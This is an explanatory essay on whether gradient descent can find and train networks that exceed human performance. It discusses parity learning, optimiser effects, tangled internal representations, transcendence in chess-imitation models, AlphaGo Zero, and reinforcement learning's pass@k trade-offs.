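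The dilemma is weaker than it looks, partly because intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to solve only one problem of one size. Suppose that finding a design for a language user takes about 2¹⁰⁰ trials, or 10³⁰. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each creature counts as one trial, evolution could have found the design by brute force, without unusual luck and whether or not P = NP. Engineers could not find it the same way, because they don't have a planet and a few billion years for the search.

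It is also more plausible than Guerzhoy allows that Earth was simply lucky. In a large enough universe, even an exponentially unlikely event happens somewhere, and observers exist only where it happens. On the self-sampling assumption, our existence is therefore no evidence against this explanation. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence against some versions of it, but doesn't rule out a single very unlikely event early on.

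The dilemma also has less force against van Rooij and colleagues' theorem than against their description of it. The theorem is about reproducing a given pattern of behaviour from samples. Evolution had no earlier pattern to match, so whatever it produced would have counted as human behaviour. Making something can be far easier than copying it from the outside. Anyone can choose a random key and encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, but an eavesdropper may never work out how to encrypt messages the same way. Someone who believes only that copying is intractable can therefore accept physicalism, P ≠ NP and an unremarkable Earth all at once.

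But van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a proof that *creating* systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. Evolution did create such systems, so anyone who believes this stronger claim has to explain how. Luck and brute force are possible explanations, but neither would help engineers much.

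## Whether gradient descent in particular can find it

Even if some method could find the weights of a superhuman network, gradient descent might not. It starts from random weights and takes small steps, each based only on the slope at the current weights. It could therefore get stuck at weights that are better than any nearby but far worse than the best, just as a walker heading downhill in thick fog might end up in a small hollow halfway up a mountain.

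*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides a trained model's shortfall into three standard types of error. Approximation error arises when no setting of the weights gives the ideal function, and estimation error arises when the training data are only a sample of the cases that matter. Optimisation error arises when training does not find the best weights for the data. In practice, none of the three is ever zero. Premise 3 can still hold, because it requires good weights and not the best ones, but it fails if gradient descent regularly stops far short of the best.

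### The worry about getting stuck

The one-weight example of gradient descent had a loss curve with a single lowest point. Adding a second layer changes this. A chain of two weights, *a* and *b*, outputs *a* × *b* × input. If it is trained on one example with input 1 and correct answer 1, its loss is (*ab* − 1)². The loss is 0 when both weights are 1 and when both are −1, but it is 1 halfway between, when both are 0. A bowl-shaped, or convex, function cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so this loss is non-convex. The loss of nearly every neural network is also non-convex.

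When both weights are 0, both derivatives are 0, so gradient descent would never leave. This point is a saddle point, not a minimum, because increasing both weights together lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it. Starting slightly to one side is enough to escape it. If both weights start at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1, the loss begins at 0.98 and is still 0.88 after five steps, then falls to 0.49 after ten and 0.05 after fifteen.

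Gradient descent can get stuck. The most common kind of unit outputs zero when its weighted inputs add up to a negative number. If this happens for every unit in a layer on every training example, the layer outputs only zeros, and small changes to the weights don't change that. The network then gives the same answer to every input, and gradient descent cannot repair it. This can happen in a network of any size, so it matters how often training from a sensible start ends in this state.

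Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trace the worry back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's criticism of early neural networks. It returned in the 1990s and early 2000s as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Researchers eventually answered it by experiment. They first trained networks one layer at a time, hoping this would put the weights in a good region. Then they found that they could train all the layers at once with well-chosen starting weights and a suitable optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into steps).

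### A three-node network that is hard to train

A 1988 theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest gives the doubters some support. It concerns a network with any number of inputs but only three units: two that read the inputs and one that combines their results. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights gets every example in a labelled list right, so a method that could decide this quickly in every case would show that P = NP.

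The proof turns a known hard puzzle into training examples. In the puzzle, people belong to overlapping committees and must be split into two teams so that no committee falls entirely within one team. Blum and Rivest showed how to construct examples that the three-unit network can fit if and only if such a split exists.

The theorem therefore concerns the worst case. Some sets of examples are hard to fit because someone built a hard puzzle into them, and there is no reason to think that photographs or sentences contain such puzzles. The theorem also concerns a perfect fit, and a network can be very useful without one.

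Most importantly, the network in the theorem has a fixed size. With more units, fitting the same examples can become easy. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the network has 1,000 hidden units, with random incoming weights that never change. Training then has to set only the 1,000 outgoing weights, which means solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, and the squared loss is bowl-shaped. Such a network may only memorise its examples and do badly on new ones, but it shows that the difficulty Blum and Rivest found comes partly from having no spare units. They also gave a case in which using a more powerful network makes a hard training problem easier.

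### Why large networks train anyway

One popular explanation is that when a network has many weights, few of the points where the gradient is zero are local minima. At such a point, the loss may curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in all of them. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, one such point in 1,024 would be a minimum for a network with ten weights, and about one in 10³⁰¹ for a network with a thousand. Nearly all the others would be saddles.

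An argument that treats the curvatures of the loss in different directions as independent cannot rule out local minima in large networks, because those curvatures all come from the same network and the same data. A better argument comes from statistical physics. On certain kinds of high-dimensional random surface, points with high loss nearly always have a direction that leads down, and the true minima cluster near the bottom. The loss of a real network is not a random surface of this kind, so the result is suggestive but proves nothing about real networks.

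Surplus parameters can also help gradient descent escape a poor local minimum. Suppose training has stopped at one, and an engineer adds a unit whose outgoing weight is zero. The network still computes the same function, so the loss does not change, but training can now adjust the new weight. With a squared loss, the derivative for that weight is twice the average product of the network's error and the unit's activity. Unless the errors and the activity happen to be uncorrelated, this derivative is nonzero, and gradient descent can reduce the loss further. A large network can have thousands of spare units, each of which may provide a way to do this.

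How much of this is proved? Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, survey the cases that theorists can solve, and two are especially well understood:

- **Deep linear networks** are stacks of layers without the nonlinear function. Their loss is still non-convex, and the two-weight chain is the smallest example. Their difficult points are saddles. From suitable starting weights, theorists can calculate the whole course of training. The network learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later.
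- **Extremely wide networks**, with the usual scaling of their starting weights, hardly change any single weight during training. Many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights, so the squared loss is a bowl and gradient descent works as it does in ordinary regression. But these networks do not develop new internal features as real ones do, and the theory often overestimates how much data real networks need.

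Theorists can also solve a few nonlinear cases, mostly with artificial data, but no general framework covers them. For the networks people use in practice, the evidence comes from observation. Simon and colleagues write that it is not clear "why simple gradient methods suffice to train such complex beasts". They think high dimensionality is probably an important part of the answer. They also expect a full explanation to depend on particular properties of deep learning and of natural data, so it would not show that gradient descent can learn everything.

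Training can even succeed when it doesn't meet the textbook condition for stability. Gradient descent on a bowl is stable only if the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is below 2 divided by the step size. In the one-weight example, the curvature was 8. A step size of 0.1 puts the limit at 20, but 0.3 puts it at 6.7, which is why the larger step made the loss grow. When researchers train real networks using all the data at every step, the largest curvature typically rises until it reaches the limit and then hovers there. The weights oscillate, but the loss still falls in the long run. Theorists have worked out that the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, but they do not know why the curvature of realistic networks rises.

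Premise 3 therefore rests on the observation that large networks with standard starting weights reach a low loss on most tasks people have tried. There are exceptions, and one of them is simple enough to analyse completely.

### Parity: a task without a slope

Somebody secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of *n* bits. The learner sees random *n*-bit strings, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the sum of the bits in those positions, and must predict the labels of new strings. If the chosen positions are the first, third and fourth of five, the string 10110 is labeled "odd" because those bits sum to 3.

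Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer on this task. The network was big enough to represent every possible answer. As they increased the number of bits, its accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing.

A nearly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. Suppose the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3, and the learner guesses bits 1, 3 and 4. The guess is wrong whenever bit 4 is 1, which is half the time. Any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so the learner's accuracy doesn't improve until its guess is exactly right.

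The gradient makes this precise. Write *h*(*x*) for the correct answer to the string *x*, with +1 for even and −1 for odd, and *p*(*x*) for the network's output. The loss is the average of ½(*p* − *h*)². For any one weight, let *g*(*x*) be the rate at which the output changes as that weight rises. Then

derivative = average of *p*(*x*)*g*(*x*) − average of *h*(*x*)*g*(*x*)

The first average is the same whichever subset is hidden, so all the information about the subset is in the second average, the correlation between *g* and the correct answers.

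There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, and their answers are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like 2ⁿ axes at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of *g*'s correlations with all of them add up to the average of *g*². For a subset chosen at random, the typical squared correlation is therefore

(average of *g*²) ÷ 2ⁿ

The same division by 2ⁿ applies to every weight. Making the network wider or deeper does not help, because it changes *g* but not the number of subsets.

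With *n* at 50, 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵. That is the factor for the squared signal, so the signal itself is about 1/2²⁵ the size of the rest of the gradient, or roughly 3 parts in 100 million. An ordinary 32-bit number has rounding errors of up to 6 parts in 100 million, so the signal is lost in rounding. Using 64-bit numbers would preserve it, but the computer estimates the averages from a sample of strings, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample's size. The computer would need about 10¹⁵ strings for the signal to stand out. In the experiment with 30 bits, rounding was probably not the main obstacle, but by the same calculation the computer would need about a billion strings.

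Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a method that relies on such gradients needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. The loss surface is almost the same whatever the answer is, so its slope gives almost no information about which way to go. They stress that local minima and saddle points do not seem to be the cause of the difficulty.

### What Gaussian elimination does differently

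School algebra solves the problem in a moment. Treat each bit's membership of the subset as an unknown that is either 0 or 1. Each labelled string is then an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose the learner sees these examples:

- 110 is odd, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1.
- 011 is odd, so *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1.
- 111 is even, so *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives *s*₃ = 1. The second then gives *s*₂ = 0, and the first gives *s*₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3. This method, Gaussian elimination, takes roughly 125,000 elementary operations for 50 bits, and 60 random strings are enough about 99.9 per cent of the time.

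So a computer can easily learn some things that gradient descent, in its usual form, cannot. It is unclear how much this matters for intelligence. Gaussian elimination relies on the exact details of each example, so a small share of wrong labels ruins it, and nobody knows a fast method of any kind for learning parities from noisy labels. Ordinary experience is noisy. Unlike with parities, a partly correct answer is also usually better than a random one. For example, a translation with one wrong word is better than a random string of words.

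Parity becomes manageable when the hidden subset is small. There are only 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, so the signal is about 1/140 of the gradient's size. A network can learn some other targets in steps. If the target is the sum of one bit, the product of that bit and a second, and the product of those two and a third, the network can learn the first term and use it to find the next. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) is part of the research on how such "staircases" guide training.

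A trained network could also solve parity problems without gradient descent finding the hidden subset. If a language model has learned algebra from textbooks, it can write out the equations and solve them. Gradient descent then only has to find a model that can apply a general method, which is very different from finding 50 secret bits.

### Showing the working

Labels for the intermediate steps can also make parity learnable. Suppose each training example includes the running total, odd or even, after every bit. At the tenth bit, the learner already has the total after nine, so it only needs to find out whether a 1 in the tenth position changes the total. A few examples are enough to decide between these two possibilities, whereas without the labels there would be 2⁵⁰. The labels split the task into 50 easy ones, and a network that writes the totals as a chain of thought can then handle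 new strings step by step.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated the benefit with small pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The network received several pictures at once and had to say whether an odd number of the lines sloped in a given direction. When they trained it only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. Yet seeing the slopes and combining the results were each easy on their own. When they also supplied the slope of each line as a label, the network learned the task for longer sequences too, within 2,500 steps.

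This supports Guerzhoy's reply to the supposed proof of intractability, that human behaviour may be much easier to learn from data that include the intermediate steps. People have published many such steps in textbooks, proofs and commented programs. But somebody has to know the steps before they can write them down. In the parity task, for example, the running totals reveal the hidden subset, so whoever writes them must already know it. For problems that nobody has solved, a system must find useful steps itself, and the training signal for finding them has to come from something other than human examples.

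### A guarantee that gradient descent can learn anything learnable

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that if any algorithm can learn a family of functions in polynomial time from a polynomial number of examples, then some network of polynomial size, trained by stochastic gradient descent, can learn it with almost the same accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a random sample of examples at each step, and they use the smallest sample, a single example. The theorem covers parities, so it at first seems to contradict the parity result.

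The network works by simulating the other algorithm. Its designers choose the connections and starting weights so that some weights serve as memory. Each training step writes to this memory, and the rest of the network carries out the computation. For parities, the memory can hold the equations for Gaussian elimination. The designers do not need to know which subset is hidden. They do not even need to know which learning algorithm the task requires, as long as they fix a limit on its running time and data in advance.

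What makes the difference is that a single example keeps its details, while an average over many examples blurs them. Abbe and Sandon also prove a limit for training on larger batches:

accuracy ≤ ½ + (*J* ÷ σ) × (1/*m* + *C*)^(1/4)

Here *m* is the number of examples averaged at each step, and σ is the size of a small random disturbance added to the weights. *J* measures how far the gradients would move the network if the labels were random. *C* measures how well one function in the family typically predicts another, and for parities it is 1/2ⁿ. The formula allows any accuracy when *m* is 1, but when *m* is very large, the last factor is close to 1/2^(n/4), so the network can do little better than guess unless the disturbance is exponentially small or the training exponentially long.

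The guarantee is less reassuring than it seems. The proof requires starting weights that amount to a hand-built computer, whereas developers start from random weights. Training a large language model also averages gradients over millions of tokens at each step, which is closer to the conditions of the negative result. A polynomial size can still be impractically large. And the theorem covers only what some efficient algorithm can learn, so it doesn't answer van Rooij and colleagues, who claim that no such algorithm exists for human behaviour. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a good learning algorithm with an imitation of it.

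Their theorem means that no argument can show that stochastic gradient descent is inherently weaker than every other efficient learner. A critic has to add an assumption about the starting weights, the batches or the noise. The importance of the starting weights may also help later stages of training, because pretraining replaces random weights with very useful ones. The OctoThinker experiment shows how much the starting weights can matter, since the same reinforcement learning worked on Qwen and failed on Llama.

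### Different optimisers, different solutions

A network with surplus parameters usually has many settings that fit the data equally well, and the optimiser influences which one training reaches. For example, suppose a model with output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ starts with both weights at zero and trains on one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 5. Plain gradient descent moves the second weight twice as fast as the first, because its input is twice as large, and ends with weights of 1 and 2. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's steps separately, moves both equally and ends with both at about 1.67. Both solutions fit the training example exactly, but for new inputs of 1 and 0, the gradient descent solution predicts 1 and the Adam solution predicts about 1.67.

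Pascanu and colleagues argue that such differences extend well beyond accuracy. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, with the pixels shuffled differently in each. Networks trained with an optimiser called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with Adam or plain stochastic gradient descent, and their internal activity occupied fewer dimensions. In a related test, reducing Adam's step size did not remove its disadvantage. The researchers propose that because an ordinary gradient is calculated for each weight as if the others stayed fixed, the weights overshoot when they all move at once and disturb more of the network than necessary. Shampoo partly accounts for how the weights interact.

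These experiments were tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe them as closer to thought experiments. Still, they support the point that a network can reach fewer functions in training than it can represent, and that which ones it can reach depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture. This matters for premise 3 because if one version of gradient descent fails at a task, another may succeed. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why some optimisers, such as Adam, train large language models better than simpler ones do.

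There is also evidence that very different networks learn similar solutions. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and the internal representations of large models tend to become more alike as the models improve, although this depends on how one measures similarity. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that, in an idealised model of stochastic gradient descent, certain deep linear networks must learn the same representation, apart from rotation and scaling. The solutions that networks share need not be simple, however. *Learning the identity* (2026) found that networks trained to return their input unchanged developed the same structures from different starting weights, and that in these structures individual layers often changed the input considerably and other layers reversed the change.

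### Perfect pictures from tangled networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, looked for a case where two networks do the same thing but work very differently inside. They found it on Picbreeder, an old website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a small network that took a pixel's position and gave its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures, picked the ones they liked, and got mutated offspring of those pictures. Nobody set a target, yet over many generations the visitors bred recognisable pictures of butterflies, apples and a skull.

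Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network to standard layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull using stochastic gradient descent. The two networks' pictures look the same. Because the inputs are positions, each unit's activity across all inputs also forms a picture, so the inner workings of both networks are fully visible.

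In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units represent features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the units show an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, some weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while every weight they varied in the copy produced meaningless distortions. They say the copy has a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

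The result was the same for two other Picbreeder images and for networks with the most common type of unit. Looking at combinations of units instead of single ones did not reveal a hidden order.

But the skull is a toy example and an unusual test of learning, because the network was trained on every position it could be tested on. There are no new cases on which its tangled internal representation could make it fail. It also learned only one picture. Training a network to draw a million different faces might do more to encourage it to represent symmetry once and reuse it, a possibility that Kumar and colleagues raise. The comparison may also favour the bred network, because visitors kept breeding from networks whose offspring looked good, which selects for weights that have sensible effects.

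The evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. It seems to have had more than one way of adding. GPT-4 got both right, either because it had a single method or because it had seen enough examples to answer correctly without one. We can't tell which from correct answers alone. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) cautions on philosophical grounds that knowledge can be less unified than Newton's mechanics and still explain things.

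Gradient descent may not be the cause of the problem. When researchers evolved networks to match fixed Picbreeder images, without visitors guiding the search, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the problem comes from pursuing a single target directly. Kumar and colleagues say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid it.

Two of them, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, have since helped to find one. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network alongside the main one. The second network compresses the main network's internal activity through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and the main network's loss includes a penalty for the reconstruction error. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty makes gradient descent favour them. Networks trained this way to draw the butterfly were visibly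 more orderly inside.

The method also sped up learning on a task where the network can be tested on new cases. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division with remainders modulo 97. In a typical run with a standard penalty on large weights, it fitted the training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the ones it had not seen. Adding the second network cut the median number of steps by a factor of about 12. This count leaves out the computation needed to train the second network, and nobody has shown the same gain in a large language model. Still, the result is some evidence that orderly representations help, and good evidence that gradient descent can find them when the loss rewards them.

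Kumar and colleagues expect tangled representations to do the most damage at the edges of human knowledge, where examples are scarce and a model must extend principles it learned elsewhere. If present models are badly tangled, they should handle new material poorly. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against the strongest form of that prediction, since few problems are further from familiar material than long-open conjectures. They are weaker evidence about fields without a proof checker, where a system cannot try many approaches and discard the ones that fail.

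## Whether a system trained on human work can exceed it

Most of a language model's training consists of predicting what people wrote. This is a problem for premise 4, that the training signal rewards going beyond human performance as well as matching it. A model that learned the task perfectly would write exactly as people do, mistakes included, so it seems it could be no better than they are. Ding and Wang (2026) apply the argument to concepts as well as skills in *Grounded Scaling*. They hold that a perfect imitator of human-labelled text inherits people's concepts and, without a strong bias of its own, will not go beyond them. This worry is known as the abstraction barrier.

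The argument is right about pure copying. A model that learns the exact mix of moves weak chess players make, and picks its moves at random from that mix, will play weak chess. But predicting what someone wrote can take more ability than writing it did.

### Predicting a record can be harder than writing it

Suppose a textbook author multiplies the primes 101 and 103 and prints "10,403 = 101 × 103". A model that must predict what follows "10,403 =" has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying them. Predicting a medical record can also be harder than writing it. A doctor writes down a patient's symptoms and, a month later, adds the result of a biopsy. The doctor didn't have to predict the result, but a model that can predict it from the symptoms gets a lower loss.

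In the late 1500s, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler later used the data to discover that planets move in ellipses. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has only texts from before 1601 and must predict each entry in Brahe's journal. The more accurately it works out where Mars will be, including when Mars will seem to move backwards across the sky, the better it does. Training would therefore strengthen any parts of the network that help to work out how planets move, even though Brahe never discovered this himself.

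A rough calculation shows how much a better theory would lower the loss. Suppose a model relying on the astronomical tables of the time can place Mars only within a band 300 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) wide. A theory that narrows the band to 8 arcminutes lowers the loss on that entry by ln(300/8), or about 3.6. Narrowing it to 2 arcminutes, roughly the accuracy of Brahe's instruments, lowers the loss by another 1.4. Kepler gave up on a circular orbit for Mars because it left errors of 8 arcminutes, so in this example the last 1.4 comes from discovering the ellipse.

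That reward would lead to a discovery only if the network could do the calculation and gradient descent found the weights for it (premises 2 and 3). Brahe's entries would also make up a tiny part of a modern training set, so a network might lower its average loss more by using its weights for something else. And the loss measures accuracy, not understanding. Astronomers predicted the planets for more than a thousand years by adding circles to circles, and a network could do the same without ever arriving at an ellipse. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that training on human text is enough "in principle". They thought the language models of early 2025 were "not quite there yet" and, like Rothschild, they point to neural networks' failure to learn Newton's laws.

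A model's writing also doesn't always show what it has learned. A model that had learned that planetary orbits are elliptical would use this to predict Brahe's next measurement. But if it were continuing an essay by Brahe about the heavens, the best prediction would be Brahe's theory, in which the Sun goes round the Earth. Bringing out what the model had learned would take a different prompt or further training.

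### People and models at the same guessing game

People are poor at the task that language models train on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess each next token in passages from the web. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every participant. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

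Part of the gap may come from the format, since people are not used to guessing fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second test, closer to what the loss measures, 54 people saw pairs of tokens and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. They did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This comparison is rough, though, because participants could choose from only eleven probabilities and some found the scoring hard to understand.

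Small models exceeded human performance at next-token prediction years ago, so human performance is not a limit on prediction. People could still write more coherently than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability over all the plausible ones. Much of the knowledge that helps a predictor do this, such as how rare a surname is, has little to do with reasoning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have outperformed people partly because they store more general knowledge, and notes that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

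### Outvoting the teachers

A model can also exceed the people it learned from by making fewer of their mistakes. Suppose chess players must choose between two moves, and each independently finds the better one 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three players is right 65 per cent of the time, a vote of eleven 75 per cent, and a vote of 101 about 98 per cent. The vote does better than any single player because the players' mistakes are independent, so the majority usually outvotes them.

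A single model trained on many players' games can reproduce the result of such a vote, because its probabilities reflect how often players choose each move. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and 20 per cent make each of three different mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and picks moves in proportion to them will also find the best move 40 per cent of the time. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the model favour the most popular move. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, the best move's share rises to 57 per cent, and at 0.1 to 99.7 per cent. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move, which is the move that would win a vote.

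Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, analyse an idealised setting in which each training example comes from an expert picked at random. They prove that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't beat the best expert, because its score is the average of the experts' scores. At a low enough temperature, it sometimes can. Suppose one player is perfect in openings but picks at random from ten moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. If half the positions are openings, each player finds the best move 55 per cent of the time overall. A model that imitates both equally gives the best move a probability of 55 per cent in every position, and each of the other nine 5 per cent. At a very low temperature, it would therefore almost always play the best move.

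To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500, the rating that Lichess gives new players. The networks learned to predict the next character in a written list of moves. Their training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, set to three levels.

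At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps. The first network's gain was about 500 points, and a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 per cent. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, and avoiding a few blunders can decide a game.

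The third network did not exceed its cap of 1500. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games. They suggest that random mistakes explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. Voting helps only with mistakes that players do not share. If 60 per cent of players fall for the same trap, a model trained on their games and run at a very low temperature will fall for it nearly every time.

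Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model could devise something no human expert could. But greater reliability can itself let a system do more. One wrong step can ruin a long proof, so a system that reasoned like its teachers but made a tenth as many mistakes could finish proofs that they could not. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about Deep Blue, which searched lines of play as its programmers did, but much faster and more accurately.

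### Learning from results: AlphaGo Zero

A system can also learn from what works, without imitating anyone. The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2017. The original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had started by learning to predict strong human players' moves. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules of the game. Its network took in the board and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Training repeated three steps:

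1. The program played against itself. Before each move, it searched through 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. It then favoured the moves that the search had explored most.
2. For each position, it stored the share of the search that each move had received and which side went on to win.
3. Gradient descent adjusted the network to predict both.

Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for each position was

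(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π × log *p*

Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and *v* is the network's estimate of *z*. The sum runs over all the moves, where π is a move's share of the search and *p* is the probability the network gave it. For example, if the network gave a move a 10 per cent probability but the search spent 1,120 of its 1,600 continuations on it, the new target was 70 per cent. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. The network can therefore always learn from moves slightly better than its own, and as it improves, so does the search.

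After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network that trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within its first 24 hours of training. Predicting experts' moves is therefore a different skill from playing well, and training a network for one can make it worse at the other.

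AlphaGo Zero supports the loose reading of the claim, which allows the network to be combined with other software, more than the strict one. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search but 3,055 for the network alone, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol.

Go is also unusually well suited to this method. A computer can simulate any number of games exactly, every game has a clear result, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength. A language model given a theorem to prove has no such opponent, and it may fail on every attempt.

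### New abilities or sharper old ones

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a language model fails all eight attempts at a problem, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from comparing them. If its chance of success is one in 10,000, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will include a success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives this as the theoretical reason for thinking that such training can only amplify abilities a model already has.

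Researchers investigate this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves each of ten problems in 5 per cent of its tries. After reinforcement learning, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. With one try per problem, the trained model solves 60 per cent of the problems and the base model solves 5 per cent on average. With 100 tries, the base model should solve over 99 per cent, while the trained model still solves 60 per cent.

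Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtook trained ones in mathematics, programming and visual problems when given many tries. With 128 tries on one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised success on a single try from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helped models find solutions already within their reach but did not teach them new ways to reason. Learning from a stronger model's written solutions extended what a model could solve, but this method cannot help the strongest model.

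One reply is that the base models were often guessing. Yue and colleagues' benchmarks include the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guesser with 1,024 tries would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, as judged by another language model. By this standard, the trained model they tested beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

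Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers should improve a model's reasoning. Suppose that a fifth of the model's attempts reason correctly and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the rest reach it by luck 10 per cent of the time. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward is 0.26. Training strengthens the attempts with correct reasoning, because their average reward is 0.64 above this, and weakens the others, because theirs is 0.16 below it.

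But guessing does not explain all of the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them at least one solution had correct reasoning. They also found that base models caught up in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is almost impossible.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in tasks that require a model to use tools over several steps. It compared 14 base models with the versions released after further training. On a simulated shopping website, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B completed over 85 per cent of the tasks at least once in 128 tries, while the released version completed only 56 per cent. However, the released version completed 26 per cent of the tasks on every try, up from zero for the base version. The comparison was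 not quite even, because the base models had extra software to help them use the tools and the released versions ran with their thinking mode off. Oh and colleagues also reduced the loss of range by adjusting the temperature to the difficulty of each problem during reinforcement learning. This improved single-try accuracy as well, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

### What the base model has to bring

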